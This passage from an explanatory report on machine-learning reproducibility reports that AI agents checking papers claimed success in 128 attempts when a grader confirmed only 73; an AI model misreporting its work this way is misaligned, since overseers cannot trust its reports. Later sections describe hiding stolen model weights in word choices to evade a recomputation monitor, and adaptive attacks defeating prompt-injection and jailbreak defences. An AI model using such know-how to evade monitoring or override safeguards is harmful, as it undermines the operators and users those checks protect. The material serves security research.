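| 20 | 0.93 points | 95% |

A second team that runs the new method once will get about 90% and find no improvement. If the original researchers had run both methods ten times and compared the averages, chance would almost never have produced a lead as large as 0.77 points.

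If the best run's score reflects a real difference between the trained models, a company that needs one good model should use the model from that run. But a paper usually makes a claim about a method, and anyone who uses the method will train their own model.

Untuned baselines can also produce results that fail to repeat. Before training, researchers choose settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, by trying different values. If they try 50 combinations for their own method but use the default settings for the older method they compare it with, any advantage they measure may come from the tuning rather than the method. A second team that tunes both may find no advantage.

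Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe other practices that raise scores. Some researchers check the test results during training and stop when they are best, or save copies of the model from several attempts and report the one that does best on the test. Both practices involve selection and leakage, because the researchers use the test set to choose the model. Some leave out difficult test cases. Others combine several models, or average the answers to several versions of each picture, and barely mention it in the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues base this account on their own experience and do not estimate how common these practices are.

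### Missing code and data

Edward Raff tried to re-create the results of 255 papers without using their authors' code, and in 2019 he reported succeeding with 162 of them, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as replicated if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the best predictor of success was how clearly the paper explained the method, and the success rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to unclear or incomplete explanations. One reason to avoid the authors' code, according to The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, is that a paper nobody can replicate without it may not have captured what made the method work.

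Most researchers still prefer to start from the original code when checking a result. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

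The increase in sharing is well supported, but the estimate of reproducibility is weak. It relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. Six of seven is 86%, but with so few papers the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues say the estimate is highly uncertain. They also counted any mention of a link to code, without checking whether the link worked. In an older study they cite, researchers could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers.

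More recent figures suggest that the increase has ended. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied papers from 2021 to 2025 at five conferences, three of which Coakley and colleagues also covered. The share with public code fell in 2025 at all five, and at two of them it had been falling since 2023. Code for some 2025 papers may still be on its way, although Hicsonmez and colleagues also found pages that had promised code "coming soon" for more than a year. They put code availability at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference.

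Estimated code availability is much higher for one conference, NeurIPS 2025. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, retrieved code for 87 of 100 randomly chosen papers. Where researchers look for code may explain part of the gap, since some authors put it only in a paper's supplementary files.

Papers that release code may also leave some of it out. Iversen and colleagues used an AI agent to trace each paper's results to the code that produced them, and it found code for every traced result in only 8% of papers. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that did not do what the paper described. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. Their check does not show how many problems the agent missed, or how often it failed to find code that was there.

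### Checking papers with AI agents

Re-creating a paper's results can take a person weeks, which is why few people do it. AI agents can now do much of the work, and in 2026 several groups used them to check papers in bulk.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents reproduce published results. It used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one result from each, usually from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. An agent received the paper, everything the authors had released, and limited computing time. It had to run an experiment itself and get the same result within a set tolerance. A separate language model then graded the agent's logs and output files, ignoring the agent's own account of whether it had succeeded. The table shows the best of four agents in each group.

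| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the existing model | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% (5 of 33) |

Released code clearly helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% with everything released to 12% without code, and that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Its smaller drop, from 41% to 27%, could be due to chance because each agent tried each paper only once.

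Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their rates tell us little about the best agents available. Agents are also improving quickly at this work. Hughes (2026) reports in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a fairly small model trained specifically to replicate papers did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from its training.

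Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, organised a much larger effort. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to point a coding agent at a paper from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, between 15 July and 2 August. Participants published a record of each attempt, and an automated judge assessed it claim by claim. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the results. The 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers:

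- 51% had at least one claim that the judge counted as verified, including 266 papers (12%) that participants reproduced in full.
- 23% had at least one claim that someone had falsified or contested.
- 242 papers (11%) got conflicting results from different teams.

Some of the errors participants found were real and important, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program that trained its model towards a different goal from the one in the paper, and scores distorted by the filler tokens that make texts equal in length. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections.

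The percentages are harder to interpret because the organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper, so having at least one verified claim is a low bar, and so is having at least one falsified claim. If each of the 16 claims in a sound paper had a 1% chance of being wrongly marked false, about 15% of sound papers would have at least one such mark. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers did recheck every claimed falsification and found that some were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one case in which the organisers withdrew a verdict because the agent had compared running times in different units.

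Cost also limited what participants could test. The first 750 applicants received $20 of computing credit, enough for about ten hours on one high-end chip at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Many participants ran smaller experiments than those in the original papers, and Abid gives this as one reason so many attempts were inconclusive.

In July, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published a third check, covering the 168 ICML papers chosen for talks (0.7% of submissions). 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI's agents completed 105 reproductions. They confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so by either count fewer than a tenth of the papers had more than 80% of their claims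 confirmed.

SAI found failures with very different causes. Some code lacked files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four papers relied on models that their owners had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments. One paper advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but in the model released with the paper, 6.31% had been trained. SAI estimated that the median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and that the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers.

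### Why an agent's failure does not show that a paper is wrong

Agents caused most of the failures in RECLAIM, where 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. In 63 failed attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, it ran the wrong experiment. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so most agents stopped long before they had to. Some failures occurred because certain software packages did not exist for the test's computers.

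In a further 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. These failures are not clear evidence against the papers, because Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people repeat the experiments on the same machines and so cannot tell an agent's mistake from the effect of a different seed or different hardware. The agents' own reports are also unreliable. They claimed success in 128 attempts, while the grader confirmed 73, although the strongest agent claimed fewer successes than it had.

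If an AI agent often fails to reproduce sound papers, its failure on a particular paper is only weak evidence that the paper is unsound. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that an agent can reproduce 41% of the sound papers and none of the others. It will fail on 531 sound papers and all 100 unsound ones. A paper it fails to reproduce then has about a 16% chance of being unsound, not much more than the 10% chance before the test. If the agent could reproduce 90% of sound papers, a failure would raise the chance to 53%. A success is more informative in this example, because the agent never reproduces an unsound paper. In practice it will reproduce some, since rerunning code that has data leakage gives the same flawed result.

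Dong and colleagues measured how often a failed check pointed to a fault that authors needed to correct. At STAI-X 2026, a conference with 36 papers, agents checked 133 tables and figures, with up to 30 minutes for each. They failed to produce results for 85, but judged that 68 of these needed no action from the authors, for example because the experiment took too long to run or the authors had already explained that the data were private. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to requests for clarification or repair. According to Princeton University's project, when people fail to reproduce a result, it may mean only that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances than its authors said.

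### What might help

Conferences have mostly responded with checklists that ask authors whether their paper describes things like the data, code and computers they used. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast documentation was improving before and after five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guidance. They tracked seven kinds of information at each conference, and improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The clear exception was hardware descriptions, especially at NeurIPS, where the share of papers including them rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the change and 11.7 points a year after it.

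This comparison may slightly understate the effect of checklists, because sharing cannot keep rising at the same rate as it nears 100%. Authors may also choose conferences based partly on their rules. But the comparison gives no reason to think that a checklist nobody verifies changes what most authors do.

Checklists look more useful when someone acts on the answers. At STAI-X, authors stated for each table and figure which command reproduced it, how long that took and how closely the numbers should match. Dong and colleagues later repeated the audit of ten papers with and without these answers. Agents asked for changes to 58% of results when they had the answers and 72% when they did not. Some of the requests that disappeared were probably based on misunderstandings. Others may have been valid concerns that the agent dropped after reading an author's explanation. Dong and colleagues illustrate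 this risk with another system, which rated papers more favourably after someone rewrote only the checklist answers.

The STAI-X audit also provides the most direct evidence that checking papers before publication gets problems fixed. Human reviewers approved 20 of the agents' requests, covering ten papers, and the conference would not publish a paper until its authors had addressed the requests about it. All 20 ended in a correction or an explanation that the reviewers accepted, though some results were still not reproduced. The conference is small, and nobody has shown that this process would work for the thousands of papers at NeurIPS.

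To address leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form that requires authors to explain, for example, why each input is legitimate. They found that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, though this was a fairly easy test because they already knew the errors. They also accept that authors can fill in the form wrongly, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

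Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a lighter check for authors who cannot share their code. Authors would submit their training logs and the model's saved predictions, and a reviewer would recalculate the scores. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. The check would catch errors in calculating or copying a score. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it would do little about leakage. It would also do little about forged predictions, and it would miss selective reporting if authors submitted only the log of their best run.

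NeurIPS has tried to give researchers a reason to repeat one another's work. The conference accepted 1,427 papers in 2019, and its reproducibility challenge that year received 173 submissions. In 2026 it made reproducibility an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* invites studies that confirm, partly replicate or fail to reproduce earlier results, as well as work on using AI tools to replicate papers. Researchers can now publish a replication whatever its result, which removes one incentive to report only surprising failures.

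The track is too new for anyone to know whether it changes which claims people believe. A published refutation does not remove the original paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that put the retraction rate for AI and machine-learning papers at 0.05%. Researchers often keep citing retracted papers, in some cases up to eight times as much as before the retraction.

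## Why the same model gives different answers

A model may answer the same question differently on different days for three reasons. The software may pick words at random on purpose, the computer may round its numbers differently from one run to the next, or somebody may have changed the model or the software around it. A user can usually switch off the random choice. Whoever runs the model controls the differences in rounding. On a hosted service, often only the provider knows what has changed.

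### Temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

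| Temperature | Look up the order (score 2.5) | Escalate the case (1.35) | Ask a question (1.0) | Deny the request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would look up the order more than 99.99% of the time. The formula does not work at zero because it would divide by zero, so most software treats zero as a special case and takes the token with the highest score. With no random choice involved, the same prompt should always give the same answer.

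Fixing the seed should make answers repeatable at higher temperatures too, because the same seed gives the same random choices. But both methods work only if the model's scores are the same in every run, and often they are not.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, the correct total, which it rounds to 1010.

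Real computers usually keep more digits, so the errors are smaller, but the order still matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) includes a test with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for every token, so its scores can vary slightly if the order of addition changes.

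Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. The calculations that a language model normally uses for inference do not depend on which core finishes first, although many people think answers vary because the chip adds results in that unpredictable order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU, the result was identical every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers.

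### How other people's requests change an answer

A user cannot control what else the server is doing, and that is the main reason why answers vary at temperature zero:

1. The number of requests changes. To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as one batch. The same prompt might share its batch with two others at night and fifty at midday.
2. The size of the batch changes how the chip divides the work. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their subtotals.
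3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the scores.
4. A near tie flips. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change can put butter ahead.
5. The texts diverge. The model reads its own output before choosing each new token, so a recipe with butter may continue quite differently from one with eggs.

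The same model can give different answers because the server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. The problem also affects servers that use other kinds of chip.

In an agent, a flipped token can change what the system does. Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service agent calls a tool by writing its name, so a few different tokens determine whether it looks up an order or passes the case to a person. The tool then returns different information, which affects every later step.

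### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the difference at that point was harmless, but differences between runs can also affect accuracy. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero, although final answers were often more stable than the wording around them.

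Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. The new kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The hardest operation to change was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. For a long text, the chip has to split this work between cores, and the usual method divides it into equal parts, so the dividing points move. The new method fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 items become three parts of 256 and one of 232 instead of four of 250. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

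Making the answers repeatable slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab timed its method on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, by having it write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, which is 62% longer than the ordinary software.

Other developers soon reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The mode was 34% slower on average than normal operation with the two faster of the three attention methods tested. The workloads and some of the hardware differed from those in the original test, so the two slowdowns are not strictly comparable. The mode also let users set a seed for each request, which made sampling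 repeatable at temperatures above zero. At launch, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, a common type of large model that uses only part of the network for each token. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and work that must be reproducible.

### Which tokens are most likely to change

A rounding difference matters most when the model is undecided. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores moves the first token's probability *p* by about

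p · (1 − p) · δ

If δ is 0.02, a token at 50% moves by half a percentage point, while one at 99% moves by only 0.02 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running ten prompts 50 times each, in batches of 2 to 16, using small open models on four types of chip. As the formula suggests, probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, and those in the middle varied most. The paper gives the middle range as 0.1 to 0.9 in one place and 0.2 to 0.8 in another. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, and larger batches increased the variation.

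At most steps, one token is clearly the likeliest. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as five points. But small chances of a change add up over a long answer. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 50-token answer would change about 5% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate how sensitive an answer is from a single run by counting the tokens that had middling probabilities.

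They also conclude that rounding has a real effect on text at temperatures above zero. This is true of any particular answer, but over many answers the effect should usually be small, since raising a token's probability from 50% to 50.5% barely changes how often it appears.

### Models on someone else's servers

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can keep the same weights, software and hardware and switch on deterministic kernels, but a customer of a hosted model cannot. The provider may replace the model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a code that helps them notice changes to its systems, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

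Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model. OpenAI says it will not change its dated versions in ways that affect the outputs, but outsiders have little means of checking this. The provider can also withdraw a version. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) counts this power among the new kinds of dependence that come with relying on a remote model.

Using an open model through a hosting company only partly solves the problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a finding that the same open model performed differently at different hosting companies. The companies may, for example, format prompts differently or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

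Products built on a model add more variation. A search tool may return new pages, a database may have new entries, and the developer may have edited the standing instructions. Fixing the seed does not prevent these changes. To repeat an agent's run, Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving everything the model received, including tool results, and replaying it.

### Rerunning studies that used commercial models

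Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tested how much this matters to researchers. They examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 also supplied code and data that looked complete. They could rerun only five of the 18, even after repairs. Two of the five reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce at all.

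Angermeir and colleagues repeated most of the experiments 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times. The table compares one result from each paper with the range that covered 95% of the team's estimates.

| Task | Published result | Range in the reruns | Verdict on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 | Not reproduced |
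| Writing search patterns from a description | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws (precision) | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Sorting messages in a computer's log | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

Random variation cannot explain the gap in the first row, because no rerun exceeded 56%. The paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which version it had used. The gap may be due to a different version or some difference in the set-up, and there is now no way to tell which.

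In the fourth row, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same experiment, so a single run could be misleading. The published figure counts as reproduced partly because that range is so wide.

Most of the 13 failures to run came from problems that also affect papers unrelated to language models, such as missing files or unstated software versions. The cause specific to commercial models was their withdrawal. Five of the 18 papers had used at least one model that OpenAI no longer offered. Ten of the 18 had not set an exact model version in their code, so Angermeir and colleagues could not test whether OpenAI keeps its dated versions stable. ACM's badges were little help in choosing papers to rerun, because about a year after the conferences, half the papers with a badge for reusable code and data did not meet ACM's requirements for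 it.

The study covers one provider and two conferences, and was done without asking the original researchers for help. Their help might have raised the success rate, but a published experiment is supposed to work without it.

### What a repeatable answer does not tell you

A deterministic model that gets a question wrong gets it wrong every time. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% and the right one 49%, it will always choose the wrong one at temperature zero. Running it again will produce the same answer, which makes the mistake look more certain.

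Testing a model with a single fixed answer doesn't show how often it would give other answers. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request at temperature zero but would comply in 2% of random samples. One deterministic test would record a refusal, but a user who samples repeatedly may get an answer.

Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference in general, on the grounds that a language model is a distribution over possible answers and reducing it to one answer per prompt discards what matters about it. They report that testing only one answer underestimated both what models could do and how often they failed, and missed rare but dangerous outputs. Some reasoning methods also need variety. One has the model solve a problem several times and takes the most common answer, which doesn't help if every attempt is identical. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the attempts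 are independent, and there are only two possible answers, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time.

They would rather developers aim for two weaker kinds of stability. Distributional reproducibility means each answer appears with about the same frequency every time someone repeats the test. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes, which is probably what matters to most users.

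The argument is convincing against testing at temperature zero, but much less so against batch-invariant kernels, which do not force a model to give one answer. With SGLang's deterministic mode, a researcher can sample 1,000 varied answers using 1,000 different seeds, and another researcher with the same set-up can get the same 1,000. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding differences, and accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits. If a customer-service agent wrongly refunds an order, its developer needs to reproduce the error to find out why it happened.

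Exact repeatability may also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and learns from their scores, often using one program to write and another to learn. The two programs round numbers differently, so the model in effect learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two programs' calculations matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

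### Catching stolen weights by recomputing answers

Repeatable calculation can also help to catch an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The choice between two equally natural words could stand for a 0 or a 1, for example, and the text would still read normally. Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by recalculating some of the answers:

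1. A separate server records every prompt and answer, along with the seed.
2. An isolated checking server, which holds a trusted copy of the model, picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model once over the prompt and answer together. This gives the probabilities at every position in a single pass, which is several times faster than writing the answer again. Using the seed, the server works out which token the model should have picked at each point.
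4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce, and the security team investigates.

The checking server may process the text in a different batch, so it has to accept any token that a rounding difference could explain, and the attacker can hide data in the choice among those tokens. In the experiments, rounding left about 2% of tokens uncertain. If each of those allowed two choices, the attacker could send one bit (a 0 or 1) every 50 tokens. An attacker free to choose any of 100,000 tokens could send about 16.6 bits per token, roughly 800 times as much.

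Rinberg and colleagues measured a looser limit. For the largest model they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. They estimate that a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of results, a difference of up to a hundredfold in the number of false alarms staff would have to investigate.

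The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot alter the records, take over the checking server, predict which answers it will pick, or send data out another way, such as by varying the timing of replies. If both servers used deterministic inference, the checker could require an exact match, which would remove most of the attacker's remaining leeway but slow down answers for every customer.

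## Why security test results often do not hold

A security test can give the same result every time it is run without showing that the system is secure. If a defence stops every attack on a list, another team using the same list and software should get the same result. But real attackers can study the defence and try attacks that are not on the list.

### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed that an image classifier could resist an attacker who had its weights and knew how the defence worked. The usual attacks follow the classifier's gradient to find small changes to a picture that fool the classifier. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to these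 attacks, for example by passing each picture through a processing step that has no gradient or by altering the picture at random first. The attacks then failed, but small changes that fool the classifier still existed.

To find those changes, Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradient. Such a processing step is supposed to leave the picture looking almost the same, so they calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. Where a defence made random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many of them. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. The attacks reduced four of the seven, tested on their own, to 0% accuracy. The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute the claims Mądry and colleagues had made for theirs.

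Researchers also broke published defences before and after 2018. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 paper whose attacks got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and a 2020 re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues. It also says that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences.

### Twelve defences for language models

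Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models forgot this lesson. Many now test a defence on a fixed set of old jailbreaks or injections, partly because automatic attacks on text are slow. One standard method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a suffix of 20 tokens. In October 2025, the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published tests of 12 defences against four kinds of adaptive attacker:

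- A gradient method uses the model's weights to estimate which changes of token would help. The team used it on only one defence and considers such methods unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes an input, sees the response and a score, and tries again. Its own weights are then adjusted towards what worked.
- In a search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using feedback from the defended system, for up to 800 queries.
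- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the automatic attack it thought most likely to work. The table covers seven of the 12 defences, all tested against prompt injection with 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The fixed attack also comes from the benchmark. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when there was no attack.

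| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks where text came from) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
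| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ, which also relies on training. They also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, two defences against jailbreaks. Data Sentinel, which checks for injections with a secret key, failed in every case.

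GPT-5 Mini's results show how a fixed test can mislead. Without a defence, the fixed attack never worked on this model, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Testing a defence with the fixed attack would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate even if the defence did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they mostly followed each original paper's testing method. They wanted to show that existing evaluations are misleading, not to find the best defence. Even the figures in the table are a poor basis for ranking, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. For example, Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini looks much better than no defence, but the team believes, though it has not shown, that attacks with a larger search budget would have high success rates on that model too.

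The 12 defences do not include designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. The team left these out because its attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases.

These attackers also had advantages that many real ones lack. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, and the team deliberately did not study how many resources each attack required. Resource use may matter to an operator, because an attack that needs more queries gives a monitoring system more chances to notice it. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Even without being told how the defence worked, the search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time, compared with 95% when it was told.

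At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario, so this gap is partly due to the number of people trying. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in June 2026

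In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models. They tested seven of the same defences and recorded the highest success rate any attack achieved against each. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with six adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

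The direction agrees with the 2025 results, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two averages come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. If fixed attacks also work more often on those 40, part of the increase comes from the choice of cases. For example, if the fixed attacks would have succeeded on 35% of the subset, adaptation would account for about seven points of the 20-point increase. Each adaptive rate also comes from only 40 cases, so the highest of them is more likely to be high by chance.

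Results also depend on how hard the attacker tries and which model is tested. In this study, adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign at most 50% of the time, compared with 96% in the earlier study, which used a much larger model and different attacks.

Training on adaptive attacks doesn't solve the problem by itself. He et al. used an attacking model to generate new training examples for Qwen3-4B, but it kept producing the same two successful patterns. The trained model resisted those patterns, yet the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The success rate of a separate adaptive search fell from 57.5% before training to 40% afterward.

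They then developed their own defence, RETA, which rewards the attacking model for variety and trains the defended model to check each action against the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of the 40 cases. That is at most three successes per attack, and three out of 40 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. The result is promising, but it comes from RETA's own designers, and nobody else had yet had a chance to attack the defence.

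### What an attack success rate counts

Two equally secure systems can have different attack success rates if the rates are measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found such mismatches in well-known work on jailbreaks. They compare the problem to a medical trial that measures survival after two years with a new drug but after three years with an old one. That comparison would be invalid however many patients took part.

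One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new method was scored on 392 answers and succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older method was scored on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

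Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from repeated attempts.

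The choice of requests also matters, because a model that answers a harmless question has not failed a security test. The 160 requests came from that earlier study, which presented them as violations of AI companies' rules, but some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

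The judge can also make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate a test will report on average is

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

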